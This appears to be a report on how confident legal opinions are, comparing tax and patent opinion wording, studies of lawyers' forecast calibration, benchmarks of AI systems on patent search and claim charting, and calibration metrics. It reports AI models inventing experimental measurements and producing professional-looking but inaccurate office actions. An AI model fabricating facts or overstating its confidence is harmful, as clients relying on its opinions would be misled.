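The "more likely than not" standard is hard to apply when a question has more than two possible answers. Rothman gives the example of a transaction that a court could characterize in three ways, with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%. The third is the most likely, but none has a chance above 50%, so in Rothman's view the lawyer cannot give a "more likely than not" opinion on any of them. Tax lawyers also disagree about evenly balanced questions with only two answers. Some argue that one answer must be more likely, so a lawyer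 can always give an opinion for one side. Rothman leans toward thinking that some questions are too close to call and that the lawyer should be free to say so.

Lawyers can add a qualifier such as "although the matter is not free from doubt". Some think "not entirely free from doubt" is slightly stronger than "not free from doubt". Rothman finds no consistent practice, and probably few clients notice the difference.

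Tax lawyers resist giving percentages in the opinions themselves. Rothman argues that percentages seem too precise, and that probability means little for a case that can't be repeated many times. The concern about precision is a good reason to round or give a range. The argument about repetition is weaker, because a lawyer can be calibrated across many different cases.

### The withdrawn rules for tax opinions

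For about a decade, the US Treasury regulated how lawyers wrote certain tax opinions. Its rules for tax practitioners, Circular 230, set detailed requirements for "covered opinions", mainly on transactions with a tax-avoidance purpose. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the lawyer had to list all factual assumptions in a separate section and avoid unreasonable ones. For each significant issue, the lawyer had to state how likely the taxpayer was to win, or say that they had reached no conclusion and explain why. The analysis had to be consistent.

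The lawyer also had to ignore the chance that the IRS would never audit the return or would settle. Percentages in tax opinions therefore give the chance of winning if the IRS challenges the position, even though audits are rare. Freedom-to-operate advice often also counts the chance of being sued, so a "10% risk" could mean either the chance of losing if sued or the chance of being sued and losing, which can differ greatly.

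Treasury withdrew the covered-opinion rules in 2014. According to Hall and Cummings, Circular 230 no longer sets minimum standards for tax opinions, but it still requires a practitioner to establish the relevant facts, consider whether the assumptions are reasonable, and apply the law to the facts. The old rules were burdensome, and Rothman thought every tax lawyer should write one covered opinion in a career but never have to write a second. The old requirement to reach a conclusion on each issue, or explain why there is none, would still suit an AI system, which can produce the extra pages at almost no cost.

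### "Would hold" and "should hold"

Transaction lawyers disagree about whether an opinion on a difficult question ought to say how a court "would" rule or how it "should" rule. The choice matters most when a company sells loans to a separate entity to raise money. To record the transfer as a sale, the company needs evidence that its creditors could not reach the loans if it went bankrupt. Its auditor usually gets that evidence from a lawyer.

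An auditing interpretation from 2001 lists wording in legal opinions that does not give an auditor persuasive evidence for treating a transfer as a sale. The version published by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, includes "the transfer should be considered a sale", "more likely than not" and "there is a reasonable basis to conclude". The interpretation also appears in the PCAOB's *Auditing Interpretations* for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. Without persuasive evidence, accounting for the transfer as a sale is not acceptable, and the PCAOB tells the auditor to consider a qualified or adverse report on the company's accounts.

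A "should" opinion would satisfy many tax clients, but it is useless on a bankruptcy question if the rule accepts only firmer wording. Lawyers who prefer "should" can argue that it is more candid, since bankruptcy judges have wide discretion and the precedents conflict. Such a rule gives a lawyer who is 75% sure a reason to write "would".

The case for "would" is that a lawyer can state an unqualified conclusion and still express doubt elsewhere in the opinion. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York considers the presence of legal reasoning enough to alert the recipient to uncertainty, and its model opinion addresses whether a court "would order" the pooling of assets. This works well enough between two banks whose lawyers know the convention, but an engineer using an AI system is likely to read "a court would find no infringement", followed by six paragraphs of analysis, as a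 confident answer with thorough support.

### Patent opinions have no agreed scale

Patent attorneys choose their own wording to state their confidence, because patent law has no equivalent of the tax penalty rules, which attach consequences to named levels of confidence, and the courts' test for a competent opinion sets no percentage. Several styles are common.

An attorney analyzing the speedometer patent might write, "In our opinion, the product does not infringe claim 10, either literally or under the doctrine of equivalents." Attorneys use this certain-sounding wording for conclusions they hold with quite different degrees of confidence. Another attorney might write that a court "should find" or "would likely find" no infringement, which is more clearly a forecast. A third might write that the company has "strong arguments" that the claim is invalid. Like "substantial authority", that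 phrase describes the arguments, not the chance of winning, and the patent owner may have strong arguments too. In freedom-to-operate work, attorneys often sort patents into low, medium and high risk, sometimes without defining the categories.

Patent opinions for investors aren't standardized either. A program announcement in the American Bar Association's legal opinions newsletter, *In Our Opinion* (2023), described it as settled market practice for underwriters to require intellectual property opinions before a company sells securities. But it reported "little to no consensus" on what those opinions should cover.

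Patent attorneys could adopt the tax scale, but the meaning of its terms is disputed. A client who received a "should" opinion on infringement would not know whether it meant 60% or 75% confidence and, unlike a tax client, would have no established custom to consult.

### Hedges that inform and hedges that protect

Some hedges help the client decide what to do. An attorney might write, "Our conclusion depends on a judge reading 'integrally attached' to require two separate parts. If the judge reads it to cover a single screen, the product infringes." The client then knows which issue matters and can ask the engineers about a design that avoids it.

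Other hedges, such as "Litigation is unpredictable, and we can give no assurance about the outcome," mainly protect the author. This statement is true of every lawsuit, so the client learns nothing from it about this product. A practical test for such hedges is whether the sentence could appear unchanged in an opinion on a different patent.

The Circular 230 disclaimer became the best-known hedge of this type. Under the covered-opinion rules, a lawyer could often avoid the detailed requirements by stating prominently that the client could not use the advice to avoid penalties. Rothman reports that tax lawyers routinely put the disclaimer on all their written communications. Because it appeared on everything, it did not help clients identify the risky advice.

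Many clauses in legal opinions both protect the attorney and inform the client. A date limit protects the attorney from blame for later court decisions and shows the client when to ask again. An exclusion for unpublished patent applications limits the attorney's responsibility and identifies a gap in the search. Removing every protective hedge would therefore remove useful information.

Excessive hedging makes the few important caveats easy to miss, even when every sentence is accurate. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York makes a similar complaint about lawyers who recite long lists of legal factors without considering which ones apply to the transaction. An AI system can easily generate 15 caveats for a claim chart, and a client who reads them all may still overlook the one about "integrally attached".

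### What pulls attorneys toward firmer conclusions

Fear of a malpractice claim makes attorneys hedge, but other pressures encourage them to sound more confident. Clients are usually paying for an opinion they can use, and a favorable one is more useful. Wood imagines a client saying, "We won't pay you unless your opinion says 'should'", but does not know how often such conversations happen. Wood also describes clients who complain when an opinion discusses the government's arguments. As an expert witness in tax malpractice cases, Wood has seen opinions whose confidence level seemed "at odds with reality".

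Deals and accounting rules can require a lawyer's confidence to reach a set level. A merger contract may require a tax opinion at a specified level before the parties can close. Buyers and sellers of public companies commonly expect a "will" opinion, and in Rothman's experience the Securities and Exchange Commission tends to demand more disclosure when lawyers use anything weaker. Under the accounting interpretation FIN 48, a company cannot record any part of an uncertain tax benefit unless the position is more likely than not to succeed. A lawyer who moves from 49% to 51% may have learned almost nothing new, but the change can alter the client's reported profit.

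Attorneys can sometimes legitimately reach a firmer conclusion by narrowing the question. Wood suggests covering fewer issues, or asking the client for a signed statement about a difficult fact, provided that the lawyer can reasonably rely on it. Similarly, a patent attorney can assume that a disputed feature works the way the client says it does. The uncertainty remains, but it is now in the assumptions. If the client doesn't read them, the opinion may mislead more than a weaker conclusion would have.

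In the survey that Hall and Cummings report, 92% of respondents said their firms had a formal review policy for tax opinions, and 73% said at least two partners had to approve one. But only 3 of 74 said their firms varied the approval requirements with the level of the opinion. So at most firms, a partner can raise a conclusion from "more likely than not" to "should" without additional review.

### How accurate litigators' forecasts are

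The best direct evidence comes from *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), by Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues. They asked US litigators to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, state the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving at least that result. After the cases ended, the researchers compared the outcomes with the original goals for 481 lawyers from 44 states. About 70% of the cases were civil.

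The lawyers gave themselves an average chance of 64%, and 57% of them met or beat their goals. The gap of about 7 points looks modest, but it combines errors in opposite directions:

- Lawyers who gave themselves 45% or less were too pessimistic. They averaged about 27% and succeeded about 48% of the time.
- Those who estimated between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated.
- Those above 65% were overconfident, and the problem generally grew with their confidence. Highly confident civil lawyers averaged 81% and succeeded 63% of the time.

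The error in the highest forecasts matters most to a client, because a forecast of 81% is the kind that leads a company to go ahead. It implies a 19% chance of failure, but the actual failure rate was 37%, almost twice as high. With $10 million at stake, the expected loss is $3.7 million rather than $1.9 million.

The lawyers were also poor at telling likely wins from likely losses. The average estimate was 54 points higher among the highly confident civil lawyers than in the pessimistic group, but the success rate was only about 15 points higher.

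Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than those with ten or fewer. Women were slightly better calibrated than men. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also cite a 1990 study of Dutch criminal lawyers in which specialists did better than general practitioners. Patent attorneys are specialists too, so they may do better than the average litigator, but a study from another country and another field is weak evidence for this.

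To try to improve accuracy, the researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before estimating their chances. The other 269 gave estimates without listing reasons. Both groups' estimates averaged 64.3%, and both groups were overconfident at the high end. The exercise seemed to help only lawyers with low estimates, who became less pessimistic. Eighteen lawyers in the first group could not or would not name any reasons. A "risks" section in an opinion therefore does not show that its author lowered the estimate to account for those risks.

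Lawyers' memories were also unreliable. In the follow-up interviews, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goals, but only 57% had met the goals they stated at the start. Two-thirds of those who fell short were somewhat or very pleased with the outcome. A lawyer who judges past forecasts from memory could conclude that they were well calibrated, or even too cautious. Checking their accuracy reliably requires forecasts recorded before the result.

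This study differs from patent opinion work. About 59% of the cases settled, so the lawyers were often predicting the outcome of a negotiation they would influence rather than a judge's ruling. They were already advocates in live disputes, while an attorney who clears a product before launch may have no opponent yet. The researchers lost touch with or excluded 378 of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, mostly because courts postponed the trials.

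Overconfidence also varied with the side a lawyer represented. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and civil defendants both forecast a 65% chance of success on average, but plaintiffs' lawyers succeeded in 52% of cases and defendants' lawyers in 63%. A company that wants a non-infringement opinion is a potential defendant, so the average bias in its attorney's advice might be small. But the average does not show whether the confident forecasts were reliable.

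### How taking a side changes a forecast

Lawyers may be optimistic about their cases because they accept the strong ones. To separate that explanation from bias, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) assigned roles at random. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading US law schools held mock Supreme Court arguments in *U.S. v. Newman*, an insider trading case. In each group of three, one student represented the government (the petitioner), one represented the defendant, and one played a justice. Afterwards, all three predicted who would win.

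About 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices. They all considered the same case, and the advocates' sides were assigned at random, so at least one group of advocates was biased. In most semesters, the students had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Receiving them five days ahead made no clear difference.

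Spamann also reminded some students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. In classes where students received their roles that day, the gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points without it. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the reminder did not remove the bias. An attorney who sincerely promises to be objective may still lean toward the client.

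The experiment doesn't measure accuracy, because the Supreme Court never decided *Newman*. The subjects were students, and they argued the case before they predicted its outcome. Practicing lawyers often have to advise clients before they argue a case, which may leave them less biased. Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the participants having no bias.

Other remedies have worked in experiments with non-lawyers and factual questions. Spamann cites one in which participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case, and another in which they estimated the parts of a probability separately and then saw the calculated result. It is hard to explain why the first worked when the similar exercise failed among real litigators. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers have more invested in real cases and so resist correction. They recommend getting an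 outside view, for example from a colleague not working on the case, but acknowledge that nobody had thoroughly tested whether this improves lawyers' forecasts.

No comparable study of patent attorneys appears to exist. Patent cases in the litigator study fell into a miscellaneous group with wills, bankruptcy, tax and other matters, and the whole group made up only 8% of the civil cases. A company choosing between a patent attorney and an AI system therefore cannot look up the attorney's expected error. As a rough comparison with the litigators, an AI system that was right 70% of the time when it stated 80% confidence would be overconfident, but less so than the highly confident civil lawyers. To find out whether it was better than a patent attorney, someone would have to record forecasts from both on the same patent disputes and wait for the rulings.

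## What AI systems get right and wrong in infringement and validity work

Nobody appears to have run that comparison, but researchers have tested AI systems on the separate steps of the work: searching for patents, comparing a claim with a product or an earlier document, and reaching a legal conclusion. Even the best systems fail often at every step, and clients are least likely to notice failures in the search.

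Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, *PatentAgentBench*. They work at PatSnap, a company that sells patent search software, and built 510 cases from patent records, official decisions and professional documents. They tested seven models, each in up to four agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its task, runs its searches and returns the results. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Hermes framework, averaged 38.4 out of 100.

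That average is of little use to a client because it covers eight kinds of work, including translation and drafting new patent applications, and counts a run that produced nothing usable as zero. The scores for individual tasks are more informative.

### Finding the patents that could block a product

For the freedom-to-operate task, Hu and colleagues collected 60 cases from China, the US and Europe in which a court found infringement. The agent received a description of the accused product's technical features and the country, but no list of candidate patents. It had to search for patents that might block the product and rate the risk from each as high, medium or low. The correct answers were the patents the court had found infringed.

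The main score is the "full recall rate". An agent passes a case only if it finds every patent in the answer key and rates each one high risk. If a court found three patents infringed and the agent rates two high and the third medium, the agent fails the case. This strict rule suits a product launch because a single overlooked patent can be enough to stop sales.

The best full recall rate was 55%, reached by three models (Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3), all in Anthropic's Claude Code framework. In the other 45% of cases, these agents missed or underrated at least one patent that a court had found infringed. The best agents found about 75% of the relevant patents in an average case but only about 66% of all the patents pooled together, because they did worse on products that infringed several patents.

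When an AI system misses a patent, nothing in its answer shows the omission. One of the court cases concerned a folding scooter and a patent on its two-stage lock. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 returned 89 candidates and ranked that patent first. In Hermes, the same model returned 100 candidates and rated 15 of them high risk, but missed the patent. The second list looks more thorough, but a company could design around all 15 high-risk patents and still infringe the one on the lock.

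The model could have rated every patent on that list correctly, but its confidence in those ratings does not apply to patents it never reviewed.

Underrated patents are easier to catch than missed ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in a framework called OpenClaw, found 68% of the relevant patents in an average case but rated only 47% as high risk. In Claude Code, it found 66% and rated about 62% as high risk. An attorney who reads the whole list can correct a bad rating, but not if the company sends only the high-risk results.

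The 55% figure has several limits:

- Every case ended in a finding of infringement, so the test can't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a safe product. An agent could rate all 100 of its results high risk without losing a point.
- The product descriptions came from court records, after a dispute had shown which features mattered. An engineer's description before launch is probably less helpful.
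- The agents had only one tool, a commercial novelty-search service that was probably PatSnap's own. Novelty searches look for similar earlier disclosures, while freedom-to-operate work depends on the claims of patents in force. A more suitable tool might raise the scores.
- Newer models now exist. Hu and colleagues used one of them, GPT-6 Sol, to grade some of the written work but did not test it.

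The results for design patents, which protect a product's appearance, were far worse. Agents received an image of a product and had to find the designs it might infringe. One combination passed one case out of 80, and all the others passed none. Agents were instructed to search with a written description instead of the image, so the test mostly shows that text searches are poor at finding shapes. An AI system with only a text search tool should tell the client that it has not cleared the product's appearance.

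### Finding prior art

Missing prior art makes someone else's patent look stronger than it is, so the client may pay for a license to a patent it could have invalidated. Missing a patent causes the opposite error, because the product then looks safer than it is.

Hu and colleagues tested this search on 80 patents from Chinese invalidation decisions and US Board proceedings. The agent received the patent's numbers and dates and had to find the prior art the decision relied on. Claude Opus 5 in the Hermes framework found 55% of it on average. Only one of the other 26 combinations of model and framework exceeded 35%.

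The share of prior art that Claude Opus 5 found depended heavily on the framework it ran in: 55% in Hermes, 29% in Claude Code and 8% in OpenClaw, where it completed fewer than a third of the cases. A provider that discloses only which model its product uses therefore tells clients little about how well the product searches.

These scores may understate how useful the searches were. A challenger needs only one strong document or combination to invalidate a claim, and an agent might find one that the official decision never mentioned, which Hu and colleagues would count as a miss.

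In a related task, agents received a technical description of an invention and had to find the earlier patents that examiners had cited against it. GLM-5.3, running in OpenAI's Codex framework, found at least one in 86% of cases but only 42% of the cited patents overall. An attorney who spot-checks such a search will usually see something relevant and may wrongly conclude that the search was complete.

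### How test design affects the scores

Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres (2026), in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models*, argue that high scores on patent-search benchmarks often reflect the benchmark's design. Their main example is a public contest run by the US patent office. For each patent, contestants received a list of 50 similar patents and had to write a search query of at most 50 words and operators to retrieve them. The top six teams scored between about 96 and 99.9 out of 100.

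The winners had found loopholes. The contest software counted words by looking for spaces, so a team could join a long query with hyphens and have it count as one word. Contestants also had the answers in advance, so they could look up rare words that appeared in only one of the target patents. Chikkamath and colleagues reproduced the sixth-placed method and scored 73 on the contest's search engine, but the same queries scored 15 on a different search engine holding the same patents. Keyword methods that used only the text of the starting patent scored 12 at most.

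The answer key was also a problem because a similarity model had picked the 50 related patents and no expert had checked whether they were legally relevant. A contestant's score therefore measured how closely a query reproduced that model's selection.

PatentAgentBench, which Chikkamath and colleagues don't examine, avoids the worst of these problems. Courts and patent offices supplied its answers, and the agents had to search without a list of candidates. But Chikkamath and colleagues also complain that researchers leave out strong baselines, and that criticism applies here. Hu and colleagues report no score for a professional searcher or an ordinary keyword search, so a company that reads "55%" can't tell whether the agent is better or worse than the person it would otherwise hire.

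### Matching claim elements to evidence

After the search, someone has to compare each claim with the product or the prior art. Hu and colleagues tested an AI agent on this step using 30 claim-charting cases and supplied all the documents. The agent had to break a text into its technical features, decide whether the comparison documents disclosed each one, and cite the supporting passages. Patent experts had already done the same work.

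Identifying features was easier than matching them to evidence. Claude Opus 5 in Hermes scored highest, with 73.9 out of 100 for identifying features and 55.1 for matching. Both scores fall when an agent omits an entry the experts had or adds one they didn't. On the simpler question of whether a feature was present or absent, the model agreed with the experts 74% of the time.

Being wrong on about one feature in four is serious, because one absent element is enough to avoid infringement. In two cases that Hu and colleagues describe, the agent marked a feature as absent when it was there:

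- One feature called for the suction and outlet portions of a siphon, and the document showed a U-shaped part whose two legs did those jobs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognized the legs, but it added a requirement for a separate partition.
- Another case involved a tensioner, a device that keeps a belt or chain tight. MiniMax-M3 replaced the mechanism in the document with one that relied on gravity, then reported that the feature was missing.

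The siphon error is a mistake in claim construction, since the model read an extra requirement into the claim's words. If the document had described a client's product, the chart would have wrongly cleared it. The finished row would look normal, so an attorney would have to return to the document to find the mistake.

Some failures were obvious. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw produced no complete chart in any of the 30 cases because it used up its output limit on reasoning. Hu and colleagues gave it a zero, the same score it would have received for 30 entirely wrong charts. But a client is much better off with no chart than with a wrong one, because they might rely on the wrong one when deciding to launch a product.

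Researchers can find out where an analysis goes wrong by testing its steps separately. Lim, Nam and colleagues do this for patent examination in *PANORAMA* (2025). A model first picks the relevant prior art for a claim from a supplied set, then finds the key paragraphs in the cited documents, and then judges whether the claim is novel and non-obvious. It would also help if systems reported their confidence in each step separately. A system that usually picks the right document but often misreads it should report high confidence in its choice of document and low confidence in the claim chart.

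### Judging validity and predicting decisions

Three other studies test models' legal conclusions. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025), which the Japan Patent Office sponsored, tested whether models could judge the novelty of claims. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 480 US patents to test how well models write office actions, the documents in which an examiner allows or rejects an application. *PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used about 15,000 cases to test how well models predict the Board's rulings when applicants appeal rejections.

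| Study | What the model received | What it had to decide | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikoma and Mitamura | A claim and the prior-art paragraphs that an examiner cited against it | Whether the claim was novel | 62% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | The claims, with no prior art, with the documents cited during examination, or with some of those documents mixed with search results | Which decision the examiner made | 53% | About 45% |
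| Jang and colleagues | The applicant's arguments and the examiner's findings | How the Board ruled | 61% | About 54% |

The best models score only 7 to 12 points higher than they would by always giving the same answer. The 54% in the last row is an estimate based on one model, Solar-pro2, which, judging by its scores, appears to give nearly the same answer every time. All three studies used older models than PatentAgentBench did, so current systems may do better.

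Predicting the Board's decisions was also easier in one respect than answering a client's question. Jang and colleagues took the two sides' arguments from the Board's written decisions and removed the Board's own opinion, so the Board had already selected and summarized the points it considered important. A company asking about a patent before any dispute has no such summary.

None of the three studies covers infringement, and every freedom-to-operate case in PatentAgentBench ended in a finding of infringement. This research therefore doesn't measure how often a model is right when it tells a client that a product does not infringe, the conclusion clients most often act on.

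### More documents did not make the answers more reliable

Surprisingly, Ikoma and Mitamura found that GPT-4o judged novelty less accurately when it was given the prior art. It was right 73% of the time with the claim alone, but 54% of the time when the same type of prompt also included the examiner's cited paragraphs.

A shortcut in the data probably explains the models' results. Applicants often add detail to a claim to get it past the examiner, so the novel claims in the data averaged 216 words and the others 112. Ikoma and Mitamura evened out the lengths in the training and validation data, but not in the test data. A model could therefore do well on the test by favoring long, detailed claims, without comparing them with the prior art.

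The other two studies also found that extra material often did not help. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini chose the right decision 51% of the time with no prior art and 50% with the documents cited during examination. When Jang and colleagues added the text of the patent's claims to the arguments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 30%, although accuracy changed little for most of the stronger models.

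A system that has the full prosecution history and all the prior art could in principle give a more reliable answer than one that has only the claim. But before a provider raises the stated confidence because a client uploaded more files, it needs evidence that its own system gets more answers right with them.

### Models lean in different directions

The best model in the novelty study, Llama 3 70B, was biased toward calling claims novel. It correctly identified 92% of the novel claims but only 33% of those that were not novel. It was right 81% of the time when it concluded that the prior art disclosed every element of a claim, but only 58% of the time when it concluded that a claim was novel. A single confidence figure of 62% would therefore have been too low for the first conclusion and slightly too high for the second.

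The errors often came from prior art that used different words from the claim or only implied something the claim required. In one case, a claim required storing "parity", a type of error-checking data. The cited text described a data transfer that implied parity without using the word, and the model missed the connection. Patent law counts what a document inherently discloses as well as what it states, so this weakness would make a system underestimate invalidity defenses.

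Wang and colleagues found the opposite bias. Models writing office actions often invented conflicts with the prior art and rejected applications that the real examiner had allowed. The two studies used different models and data, so the assigned role may not fully explain the difference. Still, the contrast resembles Spamann's finding that law students' predictions leaned toward whichever side they had argued. A company that asks an AI system only to look for infringement, or only to defend its product, may get a forecast shaped by the request. It can easily check for this by asking for both and comparing the answers.

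Models were also much better at arguing against a rejection than at deciding whether to issue one. GPT-5-mini scored 8.7 out of 10 for soundness when it wrote an applicant's reply to an office action, but only 3.1 when it was given the cited documents and wrote the office action itself. In a reply, the model only needs to answer points the examiner has already made. A manager who asks for the best argument that a product does not infringe will therefore probably get a persuasive one, even if a court would likely reject it.

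### Professional style and weak analysis

The office actions that scored 3.1 for soundness scored 7.8 for both clarity and professional style. All ten models that Wang and colleagues tested showed the same gap. Another AI model did the scoring, but its grades correlated fairly well with those of three human experts (0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

Hu and colleagues found a wider gap with newer models. They asked agents to write a formal response to each of 40 real office actions. GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code scored 94 out of 100 for addressing every objection, but 29 for understanding the case and 9 for accurate facts and citations. Claude Opus 5 scored 96 for addressing every objection and zero for accuracy. GPT-5.6-Sol did best in Hermes, where 9 of its 40 responses met the experts' threshold for usable work. An AI model graded these responses too.

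Some of the errors were invented facts. In a drafting task, MiniMax-M3 received a description of a process for recycling crystal wafers. The description contained no experimental results, but the model wrote that workers had cut the wafers at spacings of 900 and 500 micrometers and that the wafers did not fracture. In an infringement opinion, an invented measurement like that could change the conclusion about whether a product meets a claim element.

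Clients and busy attorneys often judge a document by its organization and tone, partly because these are quick to check. When a human writes the document, a complete claim chart and correct legal terminology are some evidence of careful work, since they take effort and training to produce. AI systems produce both even when the analysis is wrong, so an attorney judging an AI-written opinion has to read the cited passages and check that they support the chart.

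## How well AI confidence matches accuracy in legal tasks

Reading every cited passage takes time, so an attorney would like to use the system's confidence figures to decide which conclusions to check most carefully. Published tests suggest these figures help only a little. Models usually report higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but most overstate the chance that they are right, especially on hard questions. The tests cover logic puzzles, general knowledge, contracts and other areas of law, but none appears to cover infringement or validity.

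### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose an AI system concludes that each of ten products does not infringe a patent, and states the chance that a court would agree. All ten disputes then go to judgment.

| Product | Stated chance of no infringement | Court's finding | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No infringement | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | No infringement | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | No infringement | 0.01 |
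| 4 | 90% | Infringement | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | No infringement | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | No infringement | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | Infringement | 0.49 |
| 8 | 70% | Infringement | 0.49 |
| 9 | 60% | No infringement | 0.16 |
| 10 | 60% | Infringement | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from results. You sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, find the gap between the stated probability and the share that proved right in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

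ECE = Σ (forecasts in group ÷ all forecasts) × |share right − average stated probability|

Here the court agreed with three of the four forecasts made at 90% confidence, two of the four at 70%, and one of the two at 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15, 20 and 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the forecasts gives an ECE of (0.4 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.20) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.16, where zero is a perfect score.

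Researchers often report overconfidence alongside ECE, because ECE does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of forecasts that were right, which in the example is 76% − 60% = 16 points. This equals the ECE only because the system was too confident in every group. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overconfidence figure, as they did for the litigators that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues studied, but ECE counts both.

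The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right conclusion counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = Σ (stated probability − result)² ÷ number of forecasts

The squared errors in the table add up to 2.52, so the Brier score is 0.252 (lower is better). Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and product 4 alone accounts for almost a third of the total. Developers also use the Brier score as a reward when training models.

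Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If you pick one right conclusion and one wrong one at random, the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher stated probability, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Six right conclusions and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong conclusion. The right conclusion has the higher probability in 11 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong conclusion has the higher probability in 5. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (11 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

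### A calibrated system that tells the client nothing

Suppose a cheaper system ignores the patents and products and answers "60%" every time, because its provider has noticed that accused companies win 60% of such cases. Its ECE is zero, because six of the ten conclusions proved right. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly better than the original system's 0.252. But its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives right and wrong conclusions the same confidence, so a client with ten products and money to redesign three can't use it to choose which three.

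The original system has worse calibration but more useful information, and its provider can partly repair it by relabeling its forecasts, which would not help a system that gives every product the same number. If the provider relabeled the 90% forecasts as 75%, and the 70% and 60% forecasts as 50%, the Brier score would drop to 0.225, which is better than always forecasting the base rate. In practice, the provider would need far more than ten results to choose the new labels, and fresh cases to test them.

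The Brier score combines these two qualities. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) splits the score in a standard way into the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus a credit for separating likely from unlikely ones, plus a penalty for poor calibration. For the ten forecasts, that is 0.24 − 0.015 + 0.027 = 0.252. The system scores worse than a constant forecast of 60% because the penalty is larger than the credit.

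*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always answered 40%, the base rate, and its score was only about 6% lower (lower is better). GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration of the models tested, with an expected calibration error of 0.395. A provider that advertises a Brier score should therefore also give the score for always answering the base rate. The models tested are about a year old, but this comparison would be just as useful for a new one.

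### Asking the model for a number

A client or provider can get a confidence figure in three main ways: by asking the model, reading the probabilities it assigns to words, or repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that confidence signals are not interchangeable and that evaluators should state which one they tested.

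Asking a model for its confidence is the easiest method because it works with any chatbot, but the figures are often crude. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% as their confidence in 91% of their answers on one task. In an extreme case, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of the questions in one benchmark, so its figures could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

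A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent. Its probabilities for an event and for its opposite should add up to 100%. *Probability Contracts* (2026) checked this on 1,000 pairs. The totals for Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text, averaged 106% and ranged from 67% to 139%. One post-trained configuration averaged 180%. A client can run the same check by asking in separate chats for the chance that a product infringes and the chance that it does not. If the answers are 85% and 70%, neither is a usable probability.

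### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as a measure of its confidence. This probability often separates right from wrong answers better than the confidence the model states as a number. Across four models and two benchmarks, Kumaran reports AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for adjusted token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

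Token probabilities are harder to use for an opinion. Many providers do not reveal them. An opinion also has no single answer token, so the probability of one conclusion is split between phrases with the same meaning, such as "does not infringe" and "falls outside claim 10". Michael and colleagues encountered another problem, which is caused by reasoning. Once a model's reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the model is almost certain to give C as its final answer, however weak the reasoning was.

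That may help explain why studies disagree about the best method. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that token probabilities were best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by agreement across answers, verbal hedges and, last, stated numbers. Michael and colleagues found stated numbers slightly better than token probabilities for the three models where they could compare them, but those models had reasoned in writing before answering. Terranova and colleagues also found better calibration in English than in the other six languages they tested, which matters for freedom-to-operate work because it often depends on foreign patents.

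### Repeating the question

Agreement across repeated answers can be measured without access to the model's internals, and it has been tested on legal documents. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a contract and a statement about it, for example that the recipient may copy confidential information, and asked whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. They asked about one statement for each of 93 contracts, 12 times each, varying which other statements the model saw and which answers it had to give.

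When all 12 of a model's answers to a question agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 92% of the time, GPT-5.6-Terra 89%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 86% and Jev 80%. This was only about 5 to 9 points higher than the models' overall accuracy, which ranged from 75% to 85%. If a provider reported 12 matching answers as "100% confidence", the answer would be wrong in 8% to 20% of those cases, depending on the model.

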